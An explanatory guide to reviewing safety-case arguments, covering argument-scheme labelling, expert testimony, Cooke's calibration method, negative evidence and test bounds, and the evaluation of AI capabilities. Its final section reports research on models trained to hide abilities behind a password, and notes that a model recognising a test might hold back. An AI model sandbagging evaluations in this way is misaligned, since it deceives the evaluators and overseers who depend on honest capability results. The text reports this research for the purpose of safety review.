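- **First-order or second-order.** Both valve arguments are first-order. "The valve is reliable, because the supplier said so" is second-order, because its premise is about the whole statement that the valve is reliable.
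- **Fact, value or policy.** The premise and the conclusion can each be any of these three, which gives nine combinations.

The Periodic Table of Arguments has 36 types (2 × 2 × 9). Visser and colleagues applied it to the same debate and got a kappa of 0.689, slightly lower than for Walton's schemes. The annotators also left more inferences unclassified, 85 compared with 14, mostly because they could not decide between subject and predicate.

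Kappa was 0.851 for subject or predicate, 0.778 for fact, value or policy, and 0.658 for first-order or second-order. The last kappa was the lowest even though the annotators agreed on 98% of those items, with a single disagreement in a sample of about 50. Nearly all the arguments were first-order, so two people would usually agree by chance, and one disagreement was enough to lower kappa that far. A reviewing team that measures its own agreement should therefore report percentage agreement as well as kappa.

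The table is less useful than Walton's catalogue for choosing critical questions. A first-order predicate argument from one fact to another could be an argument from sign, from cause or from effect, and the reviewer would still have to decide which. But the third distinction is useful in review, because the annotators found it hard to separate facts from values, and safety cases contain many claims that are hard to classify in this way. "The valve fails less than once in 10,000 demands" is a fact that a test could contradict, while "The valve is acceptably safe" is a value judgement, because someone chose the criteria and weighed them. A reviewer who notices a step from a fact to a value judgement can ask who set the standard.

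### Why 0.723 may not apply to safety cases

None of these studies used safety cases. Safety cases rely heavily on arguments from expert opinion, ignorance and analogy, but the debate contained only three arguments from expert opinion, one from ignorance and eight from analogy. At those rates, a sample of 52 would contain about one such argument in total. The kappa of 0.723 therefore mainly reflects agreement on examples, causes, practical proposals and personal attacks, and gives almost no evidence about whether reviewers can recognise the schemes that matter most to them.

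The annotators also did not have to find the inferences themselves, because other analysts had already marked where each one began and ended. Those analysts reached a kappa of only 0.610, on a task that also included labelling what each speaker was doing, such as asserting or questioning. A reviewer working from a prose safety case has to find the steps as well as label them, and the mismatched counts in the legal study suggest that reviewers can disagree badly about what the steps are. A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation removes much of this difficulty because the developer has already drawn the steps.

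Assigning schemes might be easier in safety cases in other respects, because debaters interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, whereas a safety engineer has months to write. Visser and colleagues think it unlikely that their method works only for election debates, but they used one debate and two experienced annotators, and they recommend trying the method on other genres and with annotators of different experience levels.

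### One step that fits three schemes

Suppose a developer opens a pressure relief valve 300 times on a test bench and writes, "There were no failures in testing, so the valve is reliable."

The first seven choices in the key are straightforward. The step does not rely on a source, recommend an action, mention values, classify anything, use a chain of reasoning or depend on a causal relation, and it concerns an individual case. At entry 54, the reviewer must decide whether the argument refers to a characteristic sign or makes a comparison. If it refers to a sign, entry 55 asks whether the sign is absent or present. All of these answers are defensible, and they lead to three different schemes with different questions in Walton's catalogue:

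| Scheme | How the reviewer reads the step | Critical questions, adapted to the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from ignorance | A failure would be a sign of unreliability, and there was none | How thorough was the search for failures? Who has the burden of proof? How strong must the proof be? |
| Argument from sign | A clean record is a sign of reliability | How strongly does a clean record go with reliability? Would something else explain the clean record better? |
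| Argument from example | The 300 openings are examples of how the valve behaves | Is the test report true? Do the tests support the general claim? Are they typical of real use? How strong is the general claim? Did anything special about the tests affect the result? |

Suppose the argument has three faults. First, the test bench recorded the valve as open whenever it sent the command to open. Second, the tested valves were new, while those in service stay shut for years and may corrode. Third, the plant needs a valve that fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, and 300 tests cannot establish that rate. Even a valve that failed once in 1,000 demands would pass all 300 tests about 74% of the time.

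The sign questions lead quickly to the faulty recording, because it is another explanation for the clean record. The example list's question "Are they typical of real use?" points to the new valves, and the ignorance list's question about how strong the proof must be points to the missing tests. A persistent reviewer could find all three faults with any of the lists, since a thorough search for failures would include old valves and a working recorder, but not every reviewer would think to check these unprompted.

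Yuan and Kelly's engineering schemes make the choice easier here because the three questions for validation testing match the three faults. A reviewer who chose their verification testing scheme instead would have no question directly about corroded valves.

### When a wrong label matters

Kappa counts every mismatch equally. One disagreement in the debate study concerned Clinton's proposal to raise taxes on the wealthy so that they would pay their fair share. One annotator called it practical reasoning, which is about achieving goals, and the other called it argument from values. Walton's catalogue has a variant that combines the two, value-based practical reasoning, but the annotators were using only the main schemes. Reviewers who differed like this would still ask many of the same questions. One in four is therefore probably an overestimate of how often the choice of label would change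 a review, though Visser and colleagues do not report how many mismatches were this mild.

A wrong label does more harm when the two schemes share few critical questions. Suppose the developer had written "The supplier reports no failures in testing, so the valve is reliable." A reviewer who treats this as an argument from sign will examine the tests, but may never ask whether the supplier would lose a contract by reporting a failure, or whether anybody else has seen the data. Entry 1 of the key, on whether the argument relies on a source, therefore needs particular care.

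A reviewer can ask the questions for every plausible label, whereas people who build a collection of labelled arguments usually need one label for each argument. For the valve, that means ten questions, several of which overlap. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017) likewise combine different schemes when they analyse a complex argument. Lawrence and colleagues advise choosing the more general label, which suits someone who is counting arguments but could lead a reviewer to miss the more specific questions.

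### Language models that label schemes

Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein (2025), in *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, tested two models on four schemes. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model, instructions and a few examples, and they trained BERT, an older and much smaller model, on labelled arguments. Each model either chose directly among the four schemes or answered three questions from the Argument Scheme Key. The arguments came from online ethical debates and the Clinton–Trump debate.

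The table gives F1 scores, with the ethical debates before the slash and the presidential debate after it. F1 combines precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, with recall, the share of arguments that should have a label and were given it. A perfect score is 1.

| Scheme | GPT-4o-mini, direct | GPT-4o-mini, key | BERT, direct | BERT, key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.57 / 0.15 | 0.50 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.51 |
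| Values | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.42 / 0.25 | 0.76 / 0 | 0.70 / 0 |
| Cause to effect | 0.56 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.55 |
| Consequences | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.46 |

The key lowered the average score of both models on both sets of arguments. One wrong answer can lead to the wrong scheme, and GPT-4o-mini often gave one at the start. For ethical arguments from consequences, it correctly classified the conclusion as being about a course of action in only three cases out of ten. But the key exposes errors like this, so someone can reword the question.

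Each score is based on only ten arguments of that scheme. BERT scored zeros for values because it had little training material; the presidential debate contained only 15 such arguments. The "correct" labels are also imperfect. A single annotator assigned most of those for the presidential debate, and a second would have disagreed with about a quarter of them.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores on a task with seven scheme labels. Three open models with 22 to 70 billion parameters scored between 0.13 and 0.27. The lowest score came from Qwen3-32b when it was told to think step by step. In that condition, it reached its length limit before answering on 78% of the reasoning tasks, and the researchers substituted a random label. The same three models scored higher, from 0.55 to 0.91, when choosing which of two unstated premises an argument relied on. Models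 like these might therefore be more useful for finding unstated premises at stage 2 than for naming schemes at stage 3, although choosing between two premises is easier than writing one.

How fully an argument is written out also seems to matter. Heinrich and colleagues cite near-perfect scores on machine-generated arguments that closely follow the scheme definitions. A reviewer who writes out every premise before asking a model for a label would probably get better results than those reported for these debates.

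Other results are more favourable. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025) tested seven language models and report satisfactory performance from the larger ones, with reservations. In the legal study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the last argument in a submission 60% of the time. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than any tested here, so a reviewer could probably now get better results. Even with a correct label, the reviewer would still have to judge whether the argument uses its scheme well. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) distinguishes this skill from recognising the scheme.

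Reviewers should also be careful about using one model to check another. Lindahl (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude label schemes in Swedish texts and found that both did about as well as human annotators. The two models agreed with each other more often than the humans did, but a reviewer cannot tell from agreement alone whether the models were more consistent or had learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

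## Steps that rest on someone's word

The first question in the Argument Scheme Key is whether a step relies on a source. If it does, the reviewer has to examine the source as well as the claim. Two of Walton's schemes cover most such steps in safety cases.

### Seeing an event and judging it

Suppose a pressure relief valve at a chemical plant stays shut when it should open. The operator on duty reports that the pressure passed the limit and the valve did not move. A week later a metallurgist examines the valve and concludes that corrosion had jammed it.

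The operator's report is an argument from position to know. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, gives the version from Walton's 2008 catalogue, which has this form:

- Source S is in a position to know about a subject that includes claim A.
- S asserts that A is true.
- Therefore A is true.

The scheme has three critical questions: whether S is in a position to know whether A is true, whether S is honest and reliable, and whether S really asserted A. For the valve, a reviewer might ask whether the operator could see it from the control room, and whether the operator had a reason to blame the equipment. (Walton's catalogue also has a narrower scheme for witness testimony, with further questions about consistency and bias.)

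The metallurgist's conclusion rests on an argument from expert opinion. Only the first premise changes, to "E is an expert in a subject that includes claim A". The operator needs no qualifications, just a clear view at the right moment, but the metallurgist did not see what happened, so the argument depends on the metallurgist's training and the evidence left in the valve.

Yuan and Kelly quote an earlier (1997) version of the expert scheme, in which the conclusion is only that A "may plausibly be taken to be true". That wording suits a safety case better because it reminds the reader that the conclusion is provisional.

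One person can supply both kinds of argument. If the operator adds that the valve "must have been corroded", the reviewer should treat that claim as a separate step and ask what the operator knows about corrosion.

Experts can also overlook people who are in a position to know. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006 used accident data to classify fuel leaks as improbable. Yuan and Kelly cite the official inquiry, in which maintenance staff estimated that fuel couplings leaked far more often than generic data suggested.

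### Six questions for an expert

Walton's scheme for expert opinion has six critical questions. The table applies them to a corrosion engineer's statement that a steel storage tank will not leak before its next inspection, in five years.

| Question | What the reviewer asks | An answer that would weaken the step |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert? | The engineer qualified last year and has assessed two tanks. |
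| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | The likeliest leak is through a rubber seal, and the engineer's field is steel. |
| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | The engineer wrote "no leak expected if the tank stays dry". |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable? | The engineer earns a bonus if the plant avoids a shutdown. |
| Consistency | Does A agree with what other experts assert? | A second engineer recommended an inspection after two years. |
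| Backup evidence | Does E have evidence for the assertion? | The engineer measured the wall only near the top, but water collects at the bottom. |

The opinion question is usually the easiest to answer, because the reviewer can compare the safety case with the expert's own report. A developer who shortens "no leak expected if the tank stays dry" to "the tank will not leak" has dropped a condition that the expert thought necessary.

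### Forms of testimony in a safety case

The vaguest form is the phrase "in our engineering judgement". If the developer names nobody, the reviewer cannot ask about expertise, field or trustworthiness. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, lists the appeal to "improper/anonymous authority" as a fallacy. But safety cases cannot do without judgement. Yuan and Kelly report that the Nimrod inquiry described quantitative risk assessment as an art and said that nothing could substitute for engineering judgement. A developer can at least record who made the judgement, what they looked at and what would have changed their mind.

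A further problem is that expert panels can hide disagreement. Engineers proposed to store radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. Their safety case argued that the clay was stable enough for the repository to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. It said that choosing which uncertain scenarios to analyse was a matter of expert judgement, and explained how a panel had developed and considered them. Greenwell and colleagues point out that some experts may have suggested scenarios that the panel wrongly left out. They recommend that the safety case mention some of the excluded scenarios and give the panel's reasons. A reviewer would need that record to answer the consistency question.

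The same safety case assumed that people who might disturb the repository in future would have present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues accept that this assumption is hard to avoid, though an unforeseen invention could overturn the analysis. Nobody is an expert on the technology of the distant future, so a reviewer should record this as an assumption, not an expert finding.

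An independent assessor's certificate may be narrow in scope, even though it looks stronger than the developer's own judgement. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly using industrial silicone. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such certifiers have no general duty to examine the devices or make unannounced visits. A reviewer should therefore ask exactly what the assessor certified, and whether the assessor tested the product or only read the developer's documents, which would provide a second reading but no new data.

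In a hazard workshop, a group rates how severe each hazard would be. Suppose four software engineers rate an insulin overdose as "moderate" and a diabetes nurse rates it as "fatal". The group records "moderate" because most people chose it. But the severity of an overdose is a medical matter, so by the field question only the nurse's rating was an expert opinion. The engineers' ratings may not even be independent if three of them followed the first to speak. Asking everyone to write down a rating before the discussion would give the reviewer individual ratings to compare.

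### Whether an expert's word supports a claim at all

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments* (2013) that these steps are weak even when their premises are true. He reasoned that an expert's assertion supports a claim only if it makes the claim significantly more likely, and cited research suggesting that experts do only slightly better than chance and much worse than decision procedures such as a simple formula. For example, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts and found that simply extrapolating past trends predicted events better than they did.

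Mizrahi's test is easy to apply to an assessor who rarely rejects a design. Suppose 70% of the designs that reach an assessor are safe. The assessor approves 95% of the safe ones, but also 60% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 designs, the assessor approves about 67 safe ones and 18 unsafe ones, so an approved design has a 79% chance of being safe. The approval has raised the probability by only nine percentage points. If the assessor approved just 5% of unsafe designs, an approved design would have about a 98% chance of being safe.

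Markus Seidel replied in 2014 that many arguments from expert opinion are strong, and that Mizrahi's own case relies on experts, namely the researchers who study expertise. Mizrahi has a reasonable answer to the second point, since citing published data is different from taking a researcher's word. The stronger reply to Mizrahi is that experts do well at some tasks and badly at others. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust when the situation offers regular cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them from feedback.

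Experts can check only some of the judgements in a safety case against results. A weld inspector who regularly sees X-rays of the welds they passed can learn from mistakes. An engineer who estimates the chance of a once-in-10,000-years accident will almost certainly never learn whether the estimate was right. Mizrahi's evidence therefore gives reviewers good reason to ask how often the kind of judgement they are reviewing has been right before, though it does not discredit expert opinion in general.

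Neither premise of the scheme covers how often the expert is right. Lumer criticises Walton's schemes in general for leaving out a premise that would complete the argument. Here that premise might be "this expert's claims on such matters are true at least 95% of the time". Writing it down makes it obvious that somebody should measure the percentage.

### Cooke's test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this called the classical model. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert gives three values: a low one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance and a high one with a 95% chance.

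These three values create four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect to find 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in them. Cooke's calibration score measures how far the expert's results depart from this pattern:

score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the expected share of answers in interval i, and sᵢ is the actual share. χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly or worse by chance.

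Take two experts who each answer 20 questions:

| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.0009 |

Nine of the 20 true answers fell outside Expert B's ranges, when only two should have, so B is overconfident. Cooke calculates each expert's weight by multiplying the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if B's information score were twice A's, A would still receive more than 99% of the total weight. Organisers can also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert's weight is zero.

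Overconfidence like B's is common. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2018 and found that roughly seven in ten of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi examined a larger set in 2021, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Compared with averaging the experts' middle values, combining their full ranges with equal weights improved predictions by 46%, and weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the benefit came from asking for ranges and using them, which any hazard workshop could do without test questions.

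The method is less helpful for the rarest accidents. Organisers can write test questions about how often pumps and valves fail, but someone who answers these well may still misjudge a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Direct experience does not guarantee good calibration either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on familiar software projects with and without AI tools. Afterwards they estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. In a review of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, METR (2026) cited its earlier research on calibration as one reason why a survey on model use provided little evidence about risk. It also criticised the survey's sample size, framing and question design.

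### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, outside evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

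*Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*, a Ukrainian news article by Dmytro Sizov (2026), describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

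Under this arrangement, METR's staff are in a position to know what the internal data show, and they also give an expert opinion on what the data mean. Readers who cannot see the data depend on METR for both.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The terms for this report were less favourable to readers. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

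Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

### What a reader of the assessment can check

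The opinion question is the easiest to answer. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower. It covers capabilities on well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. A safety case that cited METR for the broader claim would go beyond what METR asserted.

Readers can also judge fairly well whether METR was in a position to know. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. The one clear gap is that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so METR's word cannot support a claim about that division.

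METR has a public record of measuring AI abilities, which bears on the questions of expertise and field. But nobody knows the true rate of acceleration at any AI company, so there are no test questions like Cooke's for scoring METR's estimates.

The evidence on METR's trustworthiness is mixed. METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent and quotes METR's own statement that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. However, METR does contradict Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated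 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's disclosures identify possible sources of bias, but not how much they affected the estimate.

Readers can check METR's figure for consistency with other estimates. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while an Anthropic document from six weeks earlier gave a figure of 1.5 or more. METR's figure is higher than Greenblatt's and compatible with Anthropic's, but the agreement with Anthropic is weak confirmation because METR worked from Anthropic's data.

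The backup evidence question has only a partial answer. The published evidence is mainly an index that combines benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably settle on a figure below 2.

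Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of this evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, and readers cannot tell how METR chose between them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had objected to this kind of dependence in September. She argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement.

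A reviewer who finds METR's estimate in a safety case can accept it provisionally, with its full range, and record that it rests partly on METR's word. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should see the full report and subpoena Anthropic for what else it knows. A second evaluator could also examine the same confidential evidence and write down an estimate before learning METR's. Readers still could not check the evidence, but they would know whether two experts had interpreted it the same way.

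## Steps that rest on not finding a problem

Many steps in a safety case rely on negative evidence, meaning that a search or test for a problem did not find one. For example, an inspector scans a weld with ultrasound, sees no crack and concludes that there is none. This inference is an argument from ignorance, which logic textbooks have long listed as a fallacy.

### When the argument is sound

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, contrast two examples. It is a poor argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. It can be a good argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects, since drug trials would probably have revealed them. The sound form of the scheme states this expectation as a premise:

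- If the hazard were there, this search would have found it.
- The search found nothing.
- Therefore, presumably, the hazard is not there.

Developers often leave out the first premise, and most of the reviewer's work is testing it. Walton's version is that if a claim were true, people would know it. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, objects that this leaves open who would know and why, and proposes instead that one could reasonably expect reliable evidence to be available "to us". The words "to us" matter in a review because an outsider who has seen no failures has learned very little if the supplier keeps its failure records private.

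Greenwell and colleagues hold that a safety argument commits a fallacy when it cites a lack of evidence against a claim, unless it also cites a sufficiently exhaustive search that found none. Their example is a developer who writes that all credible hazards have been identified because no evidence exists of any others, without mentioning any attempt to find them. The rule takes some judgement to apply. When two of the researchers reviewed the Swiss radioactive waste case, one labelled a passage as arguing from ignorance and the other did not, and they later agreed that the passage was not fallacious.

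The difficult word is "sufficiently", which Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, splits into two conditions. The body of information must be complete, and someone must have searched it extensively. A railway timetable lists every stop, so a traveller who reads the whole entry and doesn't see Newry can conclude that the train doesn't stop there. Accident records are seldom so complete. Yuan and Kelly report that in the Nimrod case, the official inquiry objected that the incident database might not have captured every minor fuel leak. A more careful search of the database would not have found leaks that were never recorded.

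For a step of this kind, a reviewer can ask:

1. How thorough was the search?
2. How likely was it to detect the problem in the places it covered?
3. Which would be worse, missing a real hazard or acting on one that isn't there?

A thorough inspection is easy to mistake for one that is likely to find a crack. If the inspector scanned 95% of the weld with a probe that detects 60% of cracks of the relevant size, the inspector can truthfully call the scan nearly complete, but the chance of finding such a crack was only 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%.

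### How much a clean search should change belief

Hahn and colleagues calculate the strength of these arguments with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Let h be the probability, before the search, that the hazard exists. Let d be the detection rate, meaning the chance that the search finds a hazard that is there, and let f be the chance of a false alarm when there is none. After a clean search, the probability that the hazard exists anyway is

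h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

Take 1,000 designs, of which 200 have a certain hazard (so h is 20%), and a search that never raises a false alarm:

| Detection rate | Hazardous designs missed | Designs with a clean result | Chance that a clean design is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 11% |
| 10% | 180 | 980 | 18% |

The search in the bottom row was hardly worth making, since it lowered the probability only from 20% to 18%. Its report might still read "no hazards found", just as the report of the first search would.

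False alarms only slightly weaken a clean result as evidence of safety. If the 90% search also raised an alarm on one safe design in ten, the 2.4% would rise to 2.7%. But an alarm would be right only 69% of the time, because the search would raise one on 80 safe designs as well as 180 hazardous ones. A clean result would then be better evidence of safety than an alarm would be of danger. Hahn and colleagues note that this can happen, though they expect positive evidence to be stronger in many practical settings.

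The starting probability matters more. If half of all designs had the hazard, the 90% search would leave a 9% chance of it instead of 2.4%. A developer therefore needs a better search for a new kind of system than for a familiar one to reach the same confidence.

Safety cases rarely give a detection rate, but a developer can often estimate one by planting known faults. If inspectors find 18 of 20 planted cracks, their detection rate for cracks like those is around 90%. Real cracks may be harder to see, so the reviewer should ask who chose the planted ones. Repeating a search also helps if the repeat can find what the original missed. Two independent searches that each detect half of all hazards together detect 75%, which would reduce the 11% in the table to about 6%.

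### Burden of proof and the loaded gun

Walton contends in *Arguments from Ignorance* that such arguments are common and legitimate despite their reputation. One of his examples concerns the fungicide quintozene. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) explains that the conclusion that quintozene does not harm people is based partly on experimental findings, and so not on ignorance alone. Walton connects the fallacious uses with the burden of proof. A speaker who says "you can't prove me wrong" is trying to shift that burden to the other side.

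Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the bad arguments without explaining why they are bad. Negative evidence is sometimes a good reason, and someone who gives a good reason has met the burden of proof. A critic who says that a speaker has dodged the burden must already have judged the reason to be weak. Hahn and colleagues think the argument about ghosts is weak because nobody has a test that would detect ghosts and because ghosts were improbable to begin with.

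They are right about what makes the evidence strong or weak, but a reviewer still needs the burden of proof to determine who must search for problems, which in a safety case is the developer. If a developer writes that no reviewer has found a flaw in the braking software, but the reviewers had two days and no access to the code, Bayes' theorem shows that the statement is weak evidence that the software has no flaws. The burden of proof then requires the developer to search further.

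The Bayesian account describes how people should weigh negative evidence, and people follow it only roughly. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 10, how convincing arguments were on topics such as privatised transport. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21. Changing how strongly the listener already believed the claim moved the average only from 4.32 to 4.47. That may be because the two starting beliefs, "sort of" believing and being "fairly convinced", were close together. But reviewers may well also pay more attention to the quality of a search than to how likely the hazard was beforehand.

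In Walton's other well-known example, if you don't know that a gun is unloaded, you should assume it is loaded, because wrongly assuming it is unloaded is the worse error. Hinton objects that people infer only that the gun might be loaded, and act as if it were. This objection is useful in review because safety cases tend to merge the claim that a hazard is probably absent with the claim that the developer may proceed as if it were absent.

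In the example above, 20 of the 820 clean designs after the 90% search are hazardous and 800 are safe, a ratio of 1 to 40. If an extra guard would always work and nothing better is available, fitting one to every clean design is worthwhile when leaving a hazard unguarded is more than 40 times as bad as fitting an unnecessary guard. After the 50% search, the ratio is 1 to 8, so the threshold falls to 8 times as bad.

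### The 3/n bound

When the search consists of repeated trials, a reviewer can calculate what a clean record rules out. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

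p ≈ 3/n

For the insulin pump's 400 clean tests, the bound is 3/400, or 0.75% per test. If the pump gives 100 doses a day, the tests have not ruled out an overdose on most days. Yuan and Kelly's example of validation testing is 1,000 hours of safe operation. For continuous operation, the same reasoning gives a bound of 3/1,000, or 0.003 failures per hour, which is about 26 a year for a pump worn all the time.

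These are the highest rates compatible with the evidence at this level of confidence, and the pump's true rate may well be much lower. But the developer concluded that the pump will *never* exceed the maximum. Lowering the bound to one overdose in a million doses would take three million tests without an overdose. The pressure relief valve in the earlier example, which must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, would need 30,000 openings without a failure instead of 300.

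The same check applies to an argument that Cummings presents as sound. A drug company tests a medicine on 10,000 people, an expert panel finds no evidence of harm, and Cummings writes that the panel can safely conclude that the drug does no harm. The bound on the rate of harm is 3/10,000, or about one person in 3,300. A drug that seriously injured one user in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of injuring no one in the trial, and would injure about 100 of its first million users. The panel can conclude only that serious harm is rare, which may be enough for a drug that prevents heart attacks.

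The formula applies only if the trials resemble real use and are independent, conditions that correspond to Yuan and Kelly's critical questions. Four hundred tests with the same blood sugar reading are closer to one test than to 400. Yuan and Kelly also say that testers need a reasonably large number of failures for an accurate measurement. That is true for estimating a failure rate, but a tester who has seen no failures can still state an upper bound on the rate.

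### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

Designers of flight-critical aircraft systems commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n bound, a developer would need three billion hours of failure-free testing to support that figure, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand running in parallel. Any change to the software during that time could invalidate the test record.

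Two papers from 1993 examined whether developers could avoid this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered redundancy. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and each version fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three versions fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But experiments had shown that separate teams make some of the same mistakes, so developers would have to test the combined system for as long as before to show that joint failures are rare enough.

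Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini took a Bayesian approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who begins with no particular view of the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give a probability of t/(t + s) to seeing s more. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. To be confident of a billion hours, one must either observe the system running without failure for a comparable time or start with a strong belief that it is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual grounds, such as a good development process, could justify so strong a belief.

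If only tests support a claimed chance of failure near one in a billion, a reviewer can therefore reject the step without examining how the testers worked. The developer needs another kind of argument, such as a proof about a simple piece of code, or a design in which the software cannot cause the catastrophe by itself.

### When an AI model fails a dangerous task

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. When the model fails, a developer may argue that it lacks the ability, as published safety arguments for AI have done. The unstated premise is that a model with the ability would have shown it in this evaluation. Whether that is true depends largely on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out an ability with better instructions, software tools, repeated attempts or further training.

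The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, an evaluator who tries 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing only failures, while a criminal who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. The 3/n bound also covers only the set-up that the evaluator used, so a thousand failures with a poor prompt and no tools are weak evidence of how the model would perform with a good prompt and tools.

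For example, in Meta's 2024 benchmark CyberSecEval 2, the best score on tasks that involved exploiting a buffer overflow, a common kind of memory error, was 0.05 out of 1. Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Google then built Project Naptime, which gave language models a debugger, a code browser and several attempts, and the top score rose to 1.00. A safety case that cited the original score as evidence of inability would have been wrong within months.

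In *The Elicitation Game*, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) measured detection rates more directly by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then trying to recover the ability without it. Better prompting worked on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only further training worked on the models that hid their ability most robustly. Abilities that a developer has hidden on purpose may differ from those that evaluators overlook by accident, but the result gives reviewers a reason to ask whether anyone tried further training. A model that recognises a test and holds back would also hide its abilities from evaluators.

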